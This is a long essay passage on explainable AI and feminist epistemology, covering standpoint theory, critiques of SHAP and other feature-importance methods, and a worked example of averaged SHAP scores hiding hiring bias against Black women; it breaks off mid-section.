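In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that people need to interpret algorithms as often as they suppose. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to an algorithm, and that people often want it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. A lender with that aim could start by comparing approval rates for different groups, which requires no importance scores.

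Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of a decision from its justification. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be accurate, but it would not show that the answer was a good one. Krishnan stops short of saying that researchers should abandon the concept of interpretability. Fleisher would keep it and define a model as interpretable to a person who can understand it to a sufficient degree. This definition does not specify what degree is sufficient, which again depends on the purpose.

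Fleisher thinks people who are refused a loan are owed the reasons, and that those reasons have to be true. A lender that blames a low income when something else drove the decision has failed the applicant. This requirement limits his own defence of simplification. An engineer may benefit from a LIME explanation that leaves out a real difference-maker to make another pattern clearer. But if the missing factor was the reason for the refusal, a lender that gives the applicant the same explanation has given the wrong reason.

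## What does feminist epistemology say about knowledge?

Sullivan and Fleisher both judge a simplified explanation by its purpose, but people in different positions have different purposes. A central question of feminist epistemology, which Hancox-Li and Kumar draw on, is whose purposes and experiences shape what counts as knowledge. The field grew in the 1980s, when women entered universities in larger numbers. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony, 2022) recounts how feminist historians, sociologists, economists and biologists repeatedly showed that men's dominance of their disciplines had distorted the theories, the methods or both.

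### Situated knowledge

The central idea is situated knowledge, the thesis that what people know depends on their social position and circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives everyday examples. A thief sees a lock as an obstacle, while its owner sees it as security. A man may take a woman's smile for flirtation when another woman recognises it as a polite defence against unwanted attention. Feminist epistemologists are interested in subjects where position affects what people have a chance to observe, which concepts they use and which questions seem important to them. They don't claim that gender affects knowledge of simple facts such as 2 + 2 = 4.

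Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, compares knowledge to eyesight. Dogs, insects and spy satellites detect different things and build their pictures in different ways. No eye sees everything from no particular place. Haraway calls the pretence that scientists can see this way the "god trick", and other philosophers call it the view from nowhere. She objects to it partly because nobody can hold people responsible for what they overlooked if they deny having looked from anywhere.

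Haraway is just as hostile to relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, which she calls "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She had argued that scientific facts are products of particular histories and struggles for power. She came to think that this argument, taken to its limit, gave feminists an excuse not to learn physics and left them unable to say that any account of the world was better than another.

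Haraway proposes instead that people admit where they are looking from and combine their partial views with those of others. She still wants "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". But she explains what to avoid more clearly than how to choose between conflicting partial views. Helen Longino and Sandra Harding address that problem more directly.

### Longino on background assumptions

Longino, a philosopher of science, starts from the point that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, if the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers in the sixteenth century could not detect any shift. Those who believed the Earth stands still took this as evidence for their view, while those who believed it moves concluded from the same data that the stars must be very far away.

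In research on human beings, assumptions about men and women can fill the same gap. Scientists have described human evolution from apes as a heroic drama driven by hunting, which they presumed to be men's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the data equally support accounts based on gathering food while looking after children, which scientists presumed to be women's work, or on language, which both sexes use. The anthropologist Emily Martin found similar stereotypes in biologists' descriptions of conception as a romance between an active sperm and a passive egg. Such a metaphor can influence research, since a biologist who thinks of the egg as passive has little reason to investigate what it does.

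Longino concludes that social values can affect which hypothesis scientists accept even when nobody reasons badly or ignores evidence. General virtues such as simplicity rarely leave only one set of assumptions standing. She also thinks that people are more likely to notice an assumption when it conflicts with their own values, so a community whose members all have similar values will miss some of its assumptions. For her, objectivity is therefore a property of communities. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, lists the four conditions that make a community more objective:

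- It has recognised venues for criticism.
- Its members change their views in response to criticism.
- They share public standards for judging theories.
- They treat one another as intellectual equals, apart from differences in expertise.

Some feminist philosophers worry that Longino's conditions give little help to a scientist whose community falls far short of them. Another worry is that racist or sexist researchers, if they are in a minority, could demand a hearing in the name of diversity. The philosopher Kristen Intemann replies that scientists need not take seriously theories that rest on values that long inquiry has shown to be unjustified. Longino's conditions also offer some protection, because they require the minority to respond to criticism too.

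Longino's position is a form of feminist empiricism, which holds that scientific theories must fit the evidence and that feminist values can help researchers find evidence and notice errors. An earlier version, which Harding named "spontaneous feminist empiricism", was popular with working scientists. They thought sexist results were simply bad science, and researchers could avoid them by following existing methods more carefully.

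### Standpoint theory

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that greater care is not enough to expose every bias in research. Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory can expose a bias only if the two laboratories do not share it. If every researcher assumes that hunting drove human evolution, they will not discover the assumption by checking each other's work.

Standpoint theorists look for such assumptions by starting from the lives of people with little power. Rolin distinguishes three claims in their position that are easy to confuse.

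The first is that knowledge is situated, with an emphasis on power and work. Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Society assigns women most of the work of caring for bodies and cleaning the places where people live, which frees men in powerful positions for abstract work. The better women do this work, the less men notice it, until it seems to be part of women's nature rather than work. A scholar who starts from women's lives will ask why women do most of this work and how the arrangement affects the economy and the state.

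Standpoint theorists also claim that a standpoint has to be achieved. It is a critical understanding of society that a group reaches by reflecting on its position, often during a political struggle. The model is Marx's view that workers could understand capitalism by becoming conscious of their role in it. Outsiders can contribute too. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker, yet both learned from thinking about society from those positions. She also stresses that marginalized lives supply the questions but not necessarily the answers. For example, a researcher who asks why women do most of the caring may have to study the people who make policy.

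The remaining claim is that some marginalized standpoints give an advantage on some questions. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) illustrates this with Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which Blanche, a Black domestic worker, solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family discusses its secrets in front of her as if she weren't there, and she can check what she hears against what other Black residents know. Her living depends on judging her employers' characters accurately, and unlike them, she has no reason to protect the family's view of itself.

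A novel can show how such an advantage might arise, but it can't establish that anyone has it. Wylie's better evidence comes from archaeology. Researchers there, most of them women, introduced questions about women and gender and challenged sexist assumptions in almost every active area of the field. They belonged to the first generations of archaeologists that were more than 20% women. However, nearly half of the attendees of the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Wylie concludes that social position can make a difference even to people who have not developed a feminist standpoint. This supports the claim about advantage, but also suggests that some advantages don't depend on an achieved standpoint.

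The advantage also has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who notes that oppressed people often lack access to education, and so to the history and theory that could explain their situation. Workers in a Mexican border factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but not why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes a similar advantage in academic life. As a Black woman in sociology, she noticed that what she knew from experience did not match what her colleagues considered normal, which made their assumptions easier to see. In a passage Harding quotes, Collins argues that Black feminist thought needs Black women at its centre but "cannot flourish isolated from the experiences and ideas of other groups". Those groups can develop knowledge from their own standpoints and exchange it through coalitions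 in which each remains independent. In Harding's view, this requires people in powerful groups to learn about others' histories, listen carefully and examine how they contribute to others' disadvantages.

### Strong objectivity

Harding finds the conventional standard of objectivity too weak because it covers the testing of hypotheses but not the earlier stages, when people decide which problems are worth studying and define the key concepts. Social values can enter unchecked at those stages. She proposes a standard called "strong objectivity", under which scientists should study themselves and their society as critically as they study their subject.

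She also thinks it asks too much, because it requires scientists to remove all social values from their work. In her view, values that advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted results than other values have.

Harding's position differs from both kinds of feminist empiricism in its diagnosis and its remedy:

| Position | Why sexist results survive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous feminist empiricism | Scientists apply their methods carelessly | Apply the same methods more strictly |
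| Longino's empiricism | Nobody challenges the shared assumptions | Seek criticism from equals with different values |
| Harding's standpoint theory | The methods don't cover the choice of problems and concepts | Start from marginalized lives, and study the researchers too |

Longino's empiricism and standpoint theory have grown closer since the 1990s, and Intemann has proposed combining them as "feminist standpoint empiricism". They still differ in emphasis. Longino wants many perspectives to criticise one another, while standpoint theorists expect some perspectives to be better starting points for particular questions.

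### Epistemic injustice

People who know something from experience may still find that others don't believe or understand them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice when it wrongs someone as a knower, and she distinguishes two forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's social group. Philosophers have extended this idea. Kristie Dotson describes people who keep quiet because they expect a prejudiced reaction. For example, a woman of colour who has suffered domestic violence may not tell white people about it because she fears reinforcing their prejudice against Black men. Emmalon Davis points out that people can also be prejudiced against the topic a speaker discusses, as when they dismiss a doctor's evidence about fibromyalgia because they think the women who have it just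 want attention.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make their experience understood because their group has had too little part in developing interpretive resources, the concepts and background knowledge needed to notice something and make sense of it. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, others called women humourless or oversensitive for objecting to behaviour that passed for jokes or clumsy courtship. Believing these women would have remedied a testimonial injustice without supplying the missing concept.

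Rebecca Mason argues that a marginalized group may understand its own oppression well even when the rest of society, including powerful people, fails to adopt its concepts. Gaile Pohlhaus adds that this failure can be deliberate.

Fricker proposes that listeners remedy testimonial injustice by training themselves to correct for their prejudices. Others doubt that individual effort is enough and want to change institutions as well. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that institutions can have epistemic virtues of their own.

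### Objections and replies

Harding argues that knowledge can depend on social position without every group having its own truth, because beliefs can all have social causes without all being equally true. One of her examples is the claim that women's uteruses wander around their bodies when they take mathematics courses. It is a fact about their society that some people believed such things, but the claim is still false.

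Susan Hekman presses a harder version of this objection, asking what entitles standpoint theorists to call some accounts more objective than others. Longino has a related worry, that they cannot choose which standpoints to trust without arguing in a circle. Wylie answers that accounts can be judged by ordinary virtues such as fit with the evidence, consistency with other knowledge and explanatory power. Blanche is a better investigator than her employers because she has more evidence and tests more hypotheses, and a reader can see this without sharing her position. The virtues can conflict, as when one account fits a single place closely and another fits many places roughly, so the choice depends on the purpose of the research. Wylie's reply succeeds, but only because she gives up any general claim that oppressed people know better, so researchers have to show the advantage for each question.

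Another objection is that standpoint theorists treat women as a uniform group. Some early versions of the theory traced a distinctively feminine way of thinking to early childhood, when girls identify with their mothers and boys define themselves against theirs. Black and lesbian feminists objected that theories about "women" often described white, middle-class, heterosexual women. Harding herself noted in 1986 that the traits said to distinguish women closely resembled those that advocates of a pan-African worldview attributed to both African men and women.

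Standpoint theorists responded by dropping the idea of a single standpoint for all women. Haraway rejected a single feminist standpoint in 1988, and in her 1993 essay Harding told researchers to start from many lives, including lives that conflict with each other. But the same objection applies to smaller groups, since Black women differ among themselves too. If theorists keep dividing groups, they may lose the ability to say anything about causes that affect many people. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon replies that women can experience sexism in different ways and still have it in common. So which groupings are useful depends on the question and the evidence.

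Critics also accuse standpoint theorists of giving oppressed people automatic authority. Wylie doubts that any of them ever held this view, and the distinction between a position and an achieved standpoint rules it out. Braidotti, Bracke and van der Tuin recall in *In Memoriam*, their tribute to Harding, that she spent decades correcting readers who took a standpoint to be "just an identity claim". In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) warn AI developers against making the same mistake when choosing whom to consult. The mistake is hard to avoid because it is much easier to check whether somebody belongs to a group than whether they have reflected on the group's position.

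Critics outside the field, including the philosopher Susan Haack, charge feminist epistemologists with letting politics decide what is true. Anderson replies that values may influence which questions researchers ask and where they look for evidence, but must not determine what they find. A researcher who hopes to show that women are good at mathematics must be open to finding that they aren't. This standard is reasonable and applies equally to researchers who hope for the opposite result.

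### The bias paradox

Antony identified a problem within feminist epistemology that she calls the bias paradox. Feminists criticise male scientists for being biased, but they also say that nobody can be impartial. If all knowledge is partial, it is unclear what is wrong with male partiality.

Antony solves this problem by denying that bias is bad in itself. In the neutral sense, a bias is only a tendency, such as a bent coin's tendency to land on one side. Human beings would know less without such tendencies, because any finite set of data is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses. Infinitely many curves pass through the same three points on a graph, for example, and we would never settle on one without some preference, such as one for simple curves. Antony also cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children must be disposed from the start to consider only some grammars. They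 master the grammar of their language by about the age of four without formal teaching, even though the speech they hear is compatible with many grammars.

Whether a particular bias leads people towards the truth is then an empirical question, and the answer can depend on the circumstances. Antony describes research suggesting that people instinctively assume that the members of a category share a hidden nature. She argues that social prejudice arises when useful tendencies of this kind operate in bad conditions. On this view, feminists don't have to claim to be unbiased in order to object to the hunting story. They can object that it led scientists to neglect other accounts that the data supported equally well.

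However, any test of a bias relies on further assumptions, and the people who run the test may share the bias. Antony follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in studying knowledge with the methods of science itself, so she cannot check all her assumptions at once from a neutral position. Longino's diverse community helps because its members are less likely to share all the same assumptions. It does not guarantee that they will correct a bias, and the philosopher Audrey Yap points to evidence that prejudices sometimes persist even when people encounter facts that contradict them.

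The empirical test also leaves out part of what feminists object to. As Rolin reports, Miriam Solomon warns that testing a value by its results in research shows whether it is fruitful, but not whether it is morally right. Morally bad values sometimes produce good science, and the opposite also happens. Feminists can use evidence to criticise a bias that misleads researchers, but they also need a moral argument against a bias that harms people without leading to any false belief.

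## Which values do feminist critics find in feature-importance methods?

Hancox-Li and Kumar look for epistemic values in feature-importance methods, rather than stereotypes like the heroic hunter or the passive egg, which these methods don't contain. Epistemic values are the qualities people want knowledge or explanations to have, such as accuracy, simplicity or generality. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that developers present these values as neutral and that the popular methods all share the same ones, not that the methods have values at all. They think the shared values conflict with the feminist preference for many perspectives, attention to context, and dialogue between the knower and what is known.

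### How importance came to mean accuracy

Hancox-Li and Kumar begin with the history of feature importance, which statisticians used to measure mainly to select variables. They dropped those that seemed irrelevant and hoped that the smaller model would describe a real process. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger one, 98% of the profession by his estimate, assumed that a formula plus random noise had generated the data. The other treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well. He sided with the second and defined importance by prediction, so a variable might count as important if deleting it seriously reduces accuracy.

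Leo Breiman spent thirteen years as a consultant, often for government bodies, on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles and identifying submarines by sonar. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, connects Breiman's emphasis on prediction with his work for the Environmental Protection Agency. Hancox-Li and Kumar conclude that this prediction-based view of importance became dominant for social reasons, and that a different view could have done so.

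Breiman's own examples complicate the contrast between truth and prediction. He analysed records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that every patient survived would be wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, and its coefficients identified variables 7 and 11 as important. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, and shuffling its inputs identified variables 12 and 17. Breiman then tested the models using only the variables each had identified. Logistic regression with variables 7 and 11 was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A forest with either variable 12 or variable 17 alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

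Breiman valued accuracy here because he thought an accurate model gave more reliable information about the disease. Hancox-Li and Kumar write that permutation importance only simulates removing a feature because nobody meant to remove it. But in this case, Breiman did rerun the forest without most of the variables.

They also quote him as saying that the goal is "not interpretability, but accurate information" and that interpretability "can be finessed". The first remark is about getting information from medical and genetic data. The second comes from a different part of the discussion, about stock prediction and credit rating, and follows a story about a money manager who fitted simple trees to his neural networks and showed clients the trees to keep them happy. That story supports the critics better than the combined quotation does, because the manager used explanations to placate people.

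Hancox-Li and Kumar call Breiman's advocacy of accuracy anti-pluralist. In 2001, however, he was defending a small minority and asking statisticians to adopt "a more diverse set of tools". A preference for accuracy can narrow the choice of methods once most people hold it, even if it widened the choice when few did.

The critics cite two published replies to Breiman as evidence that the field could have developed differently, but both replies are fairly mild. Bradley Efron asked in what sense the hepatitis variables were "important", and called this an interesting question that prediction methods had raised. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, liked Breiman's measure. He doubted only that importance is a property of the variable itself, because for any accurate model that relies on a variable, there should be an equally accurate model that doesn't. A third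 commentator, David Cox, came closer to the feminist argument when he said he would rather start from a question than from data. Breiman agreed that one should start from an objective, and admitted that importance still had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

The older purpose of scientific discovery also remained. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises Shapley values because they can assign importance to irrelevant variables, which makes them a poor guide for selecting features and therefore for scientific discovery.

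### Axioms and benchmarks for everyone

Hancox-Li and Kumar write most about universality, the assumption that some properties of an explanation are good for every user. Developers often state a few axioms, prove that only their method satisfies them, and cite the proof as a reason to use it. Lundberg and Lee hoped that SHAP would encourage "common principles" for the whole field. But game theorists had described some of Shapley's axioms as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". Kumar and colleagues add that if any one of the three axioms is dropped, other rules satisfy the remaining two. Only people who want all three axioms will therefore be persuaded by a uniqueness proof.

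Sundararajan and colleagues explain that axioms let researchers evaluate methods without relying on what looks right. Suppose people draw a box around the butterfly in a photograph, and researchers test whether the high-scoring pixels fall inside it. If some fall on the leaf where the butterfly sits, the method may be wrong, or the network may use the leaf. Anyone who judges by appearance will prefer a method that conceals the network's reliance on leaves. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept this reason for using axioms, but point out that developers then defend the axioms themselves as intuitive, as if everyone had the same intuitions in every situation.

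Some axioms come with a stated purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness desirable when people use the output as a number, as in setting insurance premiums, rather than just to pick the most likely label. A customer whose premium is £300 above the average can reasonably ask for a list of items that adds up to £300. This answers the question "desirable for what purposes?" However, the same paper presents two other axioms as requirements for every attribution method. Developers could make every axiom conditional on a purpose without weakening any proofs.

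Hancox-Li and Kumar also object to universal benchmarks and cite two papers that they think aspire to them. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, fit the description. They propose that the quality of an explanation method "should be independent of the task", and they measure it by how quickly and accurately people can reproduce a model's outputs:

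information transfer rate = information shared by people's answers and the model's outputs ÷ average response time

Schmidt and Biessmann's experiments used book descriptions and film reviews. Their measure suits someone who has to label thousands of texts, but it doesn't show whether a rejected applicant has learned anything useful. Fast agreement might also mean that people copy the model's mistakes, so the researchers add a ratio that exceeds 1 when people's answers match the model's answers more closely than the correct ones.

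The other citation, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), is a poor fit because its proposals are close to what Hancox-Li and Kumar want. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether all applications have the same needs, and they regard experiments with real users on real tasks as the most direct test of an explanation. They also imagine a large table, with tasks as rows and methods as columns, that would show, for example, what helps doctors identify patients with pneumonia.

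Shared tests can also reveal that a method is bad for everyone. *BSED* (2023) credits a sanity check by Adebayo and others with exposing methods whose explanations did not match the model's predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a formal definition of relevance to find similar faults in Shapley values. An explanation that misdescribes the model is no use to an engineer or an applicant. Universal standards are therefore easier to defend as minimum requirements than as a way to rank the methods that pass. Passing an automatic test also doesn't guarantee that a method helps people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans In the Loop Are Not Correlated* (2021) found no correlation between quality metrics that involve people and those that don't.

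### Sums instead of interactions

According to Hancox-Li and Kumar, developers who adopt the completeness axiom also make a value judgment, because they choose a tractable ideal over the model's complexity. Contributions add up naturally in a linear model, but the axiom requires a list of numbers with the right total even when features interact.

Kumar and colleagues had already made this case in purely mathematical terms. In one of their examples, every feature gets an equal share of the model's output, whatever its value. Suppose the output is the product of two independent features that each average zero. If their values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets ½. Yet raising the smaller value by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising the larger one by 1 adds only 0.1.

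Researchers also use additivity to evaluate methods. One metric that Hancox-Li and Kumar discuss removes groups of features and correlates each group's total score with the resulting change in the output. Even the best single-word scores for "not good" would fall short on this metric because the words interact.

Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for game-based methods to give meaningful numbers for additive models. Hancox-Li and Kumar likewise say that imposing additivity isn't always bad. They object that a proof can make the choice to impose it look like a discovery.

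Two statisticians reached similar conclusions without any feminist premises. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason why importance should be additive when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 is supposed to mean. They prefer a measure called LOCO (Leave Out Covariates), which carries out the deletion that Breiman described:

importance = prediction error without the feature − prediction error with it

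This number is easy to interpret, but like other measures based on retraining, it gives duplicate features a zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore suggest new axioms, such as that a feature should get zero exactly when the expected outcome does not depend on it. They call removing correlation effects a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases. Their work supports the criticism of additivity, but it also gives a reason not to distrust axioms in general, since they use axioms to show what is wrong with Shapley values.

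### The model without its setting

Chen and colleagues say the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose, but they add that being true to the model is best "for most applications of explainable AI". Hancox-Li and Kumar take this remark as a sign that Chen and colleagues put the model before the people it affects. They also criticise the loan experiment for changing one feature at a time, since, for example, someone who closes a credit card to reduce their number of accounts also lowers their total credit limit.

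This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't show that observational scores would serve applicants better. Applicants need to know what their own actions would cause, and correlations among past applicants don't show that. For example, people with high incomes may tend to have long credit histories, but a pay rise won't lengthen anyone's history. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's formula uses race, however, has good reason to look at the model in isolation.

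Hancox-Li and Kumar see a similar outlook in implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues. It requires a method to give two networks the same scores if they produce the same output for every input, however they calculate it. That seems reasonable for applicants, who experience only the output. But researchers who trace a model's internal steps, as Anthropic researchers do with attribution graphs, need methods that break this rule.

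### Software that hides the choices

Developers usually distribute these methods as packages that a data scientist can run with a few lines of code. Programmers call this modular design and consider it good practice because users don't have to understand the details. Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that hiding details is not neutral while researchers still disagree about them. They compare this practice with the "portability trap", Selbst and others' term for the assumption that a fairness tool built for one setting will work in another.

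SHAP's default way of filling in features illustrates the problem, because users who don't know there is a choice accept the default without realising that they have taken a side. Those who do know can choose for themselves. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that the version for decision trees offers both options, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both kinds of score with the package and compares the results.

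Packages also let people check a model when they could not program the calculation themselves. Breiman wanted to supply reliable general-purpose tools because many people who analyse data lack the time and training to build their own. Hancox-Li and Kumar connect the demand for quick results with the government contracts he had worked on. Later users could apply his tools in a plug-and-play way, without studying their data first, but one of Breiman's own rules was to "live with the data" before modelling. To detect chlorine compounds from their mass spectra, he first researched how chlorine shows up in such data, then built that knowledge into 1,500 yes-or-no questions.

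### The standard methods paper

Hancox-Li and Kumar think these values are built into a common recipe for research papers:

1. Propose a new way to explain black-box models.
2. Show that it has certain desirable properties, usually by stating axioms and proving that the method satisfies them.
3. Apply it to some datasets and check that the explanations "make sense".

Some researchers add a user study, often recruiting participants through a general online platform and telling them little about why anyone needs the prediction or explanation. Step 3 also brings back the judgement by appearance that axioms were supposed to replace.

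Nobody can test a new method in every setting, so some division of labour is sensible. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the evidence should match the claim, so a paper about a general method needs general tests, and a paper about an application needs to show success in that application. They add that experiments with people take time and money and can be unethical, but they consider tests without people most appropriate for kinds of explanation that such experiments have already validated. The recipe omits that validation, so the criticism holds even by the standards of researchers who want more formal evaluation.

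### From "could have been different" to "should be different"

The historical part of the argument shows at most that the field could have developed differently. That undermines one defence of current methods, that any rational person would have chosen them, but it doesn't show that the methods are bad. Feminist epistemology also grew partly because of circumstances, such as the arrival of more women in universities, and that is no objection to it.

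Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that instrumentalism, the view that a model's worth lies in its usefulness for prediction rather than its truth, may be neither feminist nor anti-feminist. In a footnote, they cite one work that treats it as contrary to feminism and another expressing doubt that opposing it helps feminist goals. They therefore base their argument for a conflict with feminism mainly on pluralism.

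A single method with a narrow purpose conflicts with pluralism only if researchers treat one kind of method as right for everyone, or if the whole field has the same values. Whether it does is debatable. Hancox-Li and Kumar write of a "uniformity of values", whereas Mattioli and colleagues find that popular methods rest on widely varying assumptions about what an explanation is. Both could be right, since developers who disagree about this can still all publish axioms, benchmarks and packages.

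The conclusion that the field should change needs a further premise. It could be that feminist values are correct, but that will persuade few people who don't already hold them. Antony gives those people a reason to resist because, as Scheman (2013) understands her, reliable methods are valuable to everyone for whom truth is valuable, and are therefore immune from political criticism. But a method is reliable only for some questions, and people can still argue politically about whose questions researchers should answer.

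The other candidate is evidence that a different method would serve a particular group better for a particular purpose. Some evidence of this kind now exists about additivity. In 2022 Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores that are complete and linear can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in its inputs. An applicant who wants recourse therefore has reason to prefer another kind of explanation, whether or not they agree with feminism.

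### What the feminist premises add

Many researchers outside feminist philosophy also recommend starting with the task, including Cox (2001) and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes a separate step to find out what a task and its users require, which then guides the design of the method. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote other statisticians who say that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only several definitions with different drawbacks. The emphasis on prediction also has critics, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who recalls his unhappiness with it in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020).

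Feminism would therefore add little if it meant only "consider the context". In *Feminist epistemology*, Code (1998) treats the question of how feminism changes method as central to the field, and says the answers don't reduce to one closed set of principles. For feature importance, the most distinctive answer is standpoint theory's claim that some marginalized standpoints give an advantage on some questions. Fazelpour and Fleisher trace this advantage to concepts, habits of attention and skills of recognition that people in those positions have developed.

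Standpoint theory goes beyond a call for context because it bears on who defines the task. A bank can follow the advice to start with the user and decide that the user is its own compliance department. Its explanations might then serve that department well but be useless to the people the bank turns down. Standpoint theory gives the developer a reason to start with those people. Harding's strong objectivity would also have researchers examine why they found the compliance department's problem more interesting than that of the people turned down.

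Yet Hancox-Li and Kumar use this claim about the knowledge of marginalized people mainly in their proposals for improvement, and hardly at all in their diagnosis. Their case against axioms, additivity and modular software relies on pluralism and context, which many statisticians and designers also accept. They reject abandoning formal methods and instead ask researchers to state what each framework leaves out. The wider feminist criticism of abstraction has continued, for instance in *Abstracted Away* (2026), directed at AI research communities as a whole.

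The standpoint claim is also the riskiest part of the argument, because it could be false for explanations of models. If it is true, people harmed by a model's decisions should notice faults in its explanations that developers and randomly recruited testers miss. Researchers could check this by giving all three groups the same explanations.

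## Can a standard analysis miss discrimination against a small group?

*Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that specialists in explanation methods can't reliably find bias on their own. In its simulated example, an employer checks its recruitment system with SHAP, finds the results reassuring, and doesn't notice that the system rejects every Black woman.

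### The hiring simulation

Huang and colleagues made up 120 job applications with five features: teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. They trained a neural network on invented hiring decisions and ran Kernel SHAP on its outputs. A real employer may have thousands of applicants and a hundred features, so they assumed an analyst would look at averages. They averaged the absolute values of each feature's SHAP scores over all applicants. Willingness to work nights and experience had the highest averages, while race, gender and teamwork skills seemed to matter little.

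Huang and colleagues trained another network on hiring data that contained no racial or gender bias. This network also had small non-zero scores for race and gender, because of random variation. An analyst who treated every small score as discrimination would accuse fair systems too, so Huang and colleagues expect analysts to dismiss such scores as noise.

Huang and colleagues had built the original hiring data to be neutral towards Black men, white men and white women but strongly biased against Black women. The four groups had equal average qualifications, but the network rejected all ten Black women, compared with an average rejection rate of 72%. This bias is intersectional, which means it is against a combination of identities and need not appear for any of them alone. When they averaged the scores over just the ten Black women, race and gender scored much higher than in the whole pool.

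### A case to work by hand

A smaller example shows why the averages looked so reassuring. Suppose a model uses only race and gender to score 120 applicants: 10 Black women, 30 Black men, 20 white women and 60 white men. It gives Black women a score of 0 and everyone else a score of 1.

A quarter of the applicants are women and a third are Black. Under the interventional choice, which fills in unknown facts from the whole pool, the expected scores for a Black woman are:

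| What the analyst knows | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 ÷ 120 = 0.917 |
| She is Black | 0.75 (the chance of drawing a man) |
| She is a woman | 0.667 (the chance of drawing a white applicant) |
| Both | 0 |

Her race lowers the expected score by 0.167 if the analyst learns it first, and by 0.667 if the analyst learns it second. Gender lowers it by 0.25 or 0.75. The Shapley values are the averages:

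race = ½ × (−0.167 − 0.667) = −0.42

gender = ½ × (−0.25 − 0.75) = −0.50

The same steps give everybody else's scores. (Race and gender are independent in this pool, so the observational choice would give the same results.)

| Group | Applicants | Race | Gender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | −0.417 | −0.500 | −0.917 |
| Black men | 30 | −0.083 | +0.167 | +0.083 |
| White women | 20 | +0.208 | −0.125 | +0.083 |
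| White men | 60 | +0.042 | +0.042 | +0.083 |
| Average size | 120 | 0.111 | 0.125 | |

### Why the averages were reassuring

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why SHAP fails here, and the small example supports two of them.

Averaging hides the bias. A Black woman's scores are about four times the averages for the whole pool, because Black women make up a twelfth of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is a common practice rather than a part of SHAP. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, who developed SHAP, had warned in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that a feature with low average importance can be extremely important for particular individuals. They recommended plots with one dot per person, on which a rare but large effect appears as a long tail.

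An analyst also can't detect the interaction from one applicant's separate scores. Suppose a different model took 0.625 points off every Black applicant and 0.667 off every woman, with no interaction between race and gender. A Black woman would get the same SHAP scores as before, −0.42 for race and −0.50 for gender. The analyst can find the interaction by comparing groups, because Black men would get −0.42 for race under this model, instead of −0.08 under the original.

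Huang and colleagues' further claim that SHAP systematically underestimates intersectional bias is weaker. They add up a Black woman's SHAP scores for race and gender, then compare the total with how much her score would change if she were not a Black woman. In the example, her score would rise by 1, while her SHAP scores add up to −0.92, which is her whole shortfall from the average applicant. The missing 0.08 arises only because the average includes Black women, so in this example the underestimate equals the group's share of the pool and is smallest for the smallest groups.

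They also object that SHAP gives extra weight to small changes, such as changing only an applicant's race. The weights affect how SHAP divides the credit among the features, but they can't reduce the total, because completeness fixes it.

SHAP can still credit other features with part of the effect of race and gender. Suppose the model also gives 0 to anyone who can't work nights, and half of each group can. A Black woman who can work nights gets a combined −0.73 for race and gender, although she would have scored 1 if either had been different. One who can't work nights gets −0.19, although changing her race or gender would not have helped her. Huang and colleagues prefer to test for bias by changing the person's identity. Compared with that test, SHAP understates the bias against the first woman and overstates it against the second.

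### Scoring the interaction

The interaction in the original example has a simple measure, which is how far the expected score with both facts departs from what the two facts would do separately:

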